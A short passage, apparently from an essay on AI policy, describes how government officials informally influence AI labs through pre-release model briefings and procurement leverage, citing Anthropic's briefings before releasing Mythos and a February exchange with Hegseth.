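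Officials can also influence a lab by asking to see a model before its release. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making Mythos available outside the company in April 2026, and later gave government partners access. Nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that Anthropic needed their permission. But if labs came to expect trouble whenever they released a model over official objections, these requests would work like an informal license. Companies may accept this more readily than a formal order, partly because they cannot challenge a friendly conversation in court.

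These tools work best when the government has alternatives or wants to restrict a model. They are less useful if the armed forces urgently need a model that only one lab has and that lab refuses to supply it. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so he had little practical reason to try to take over the company.
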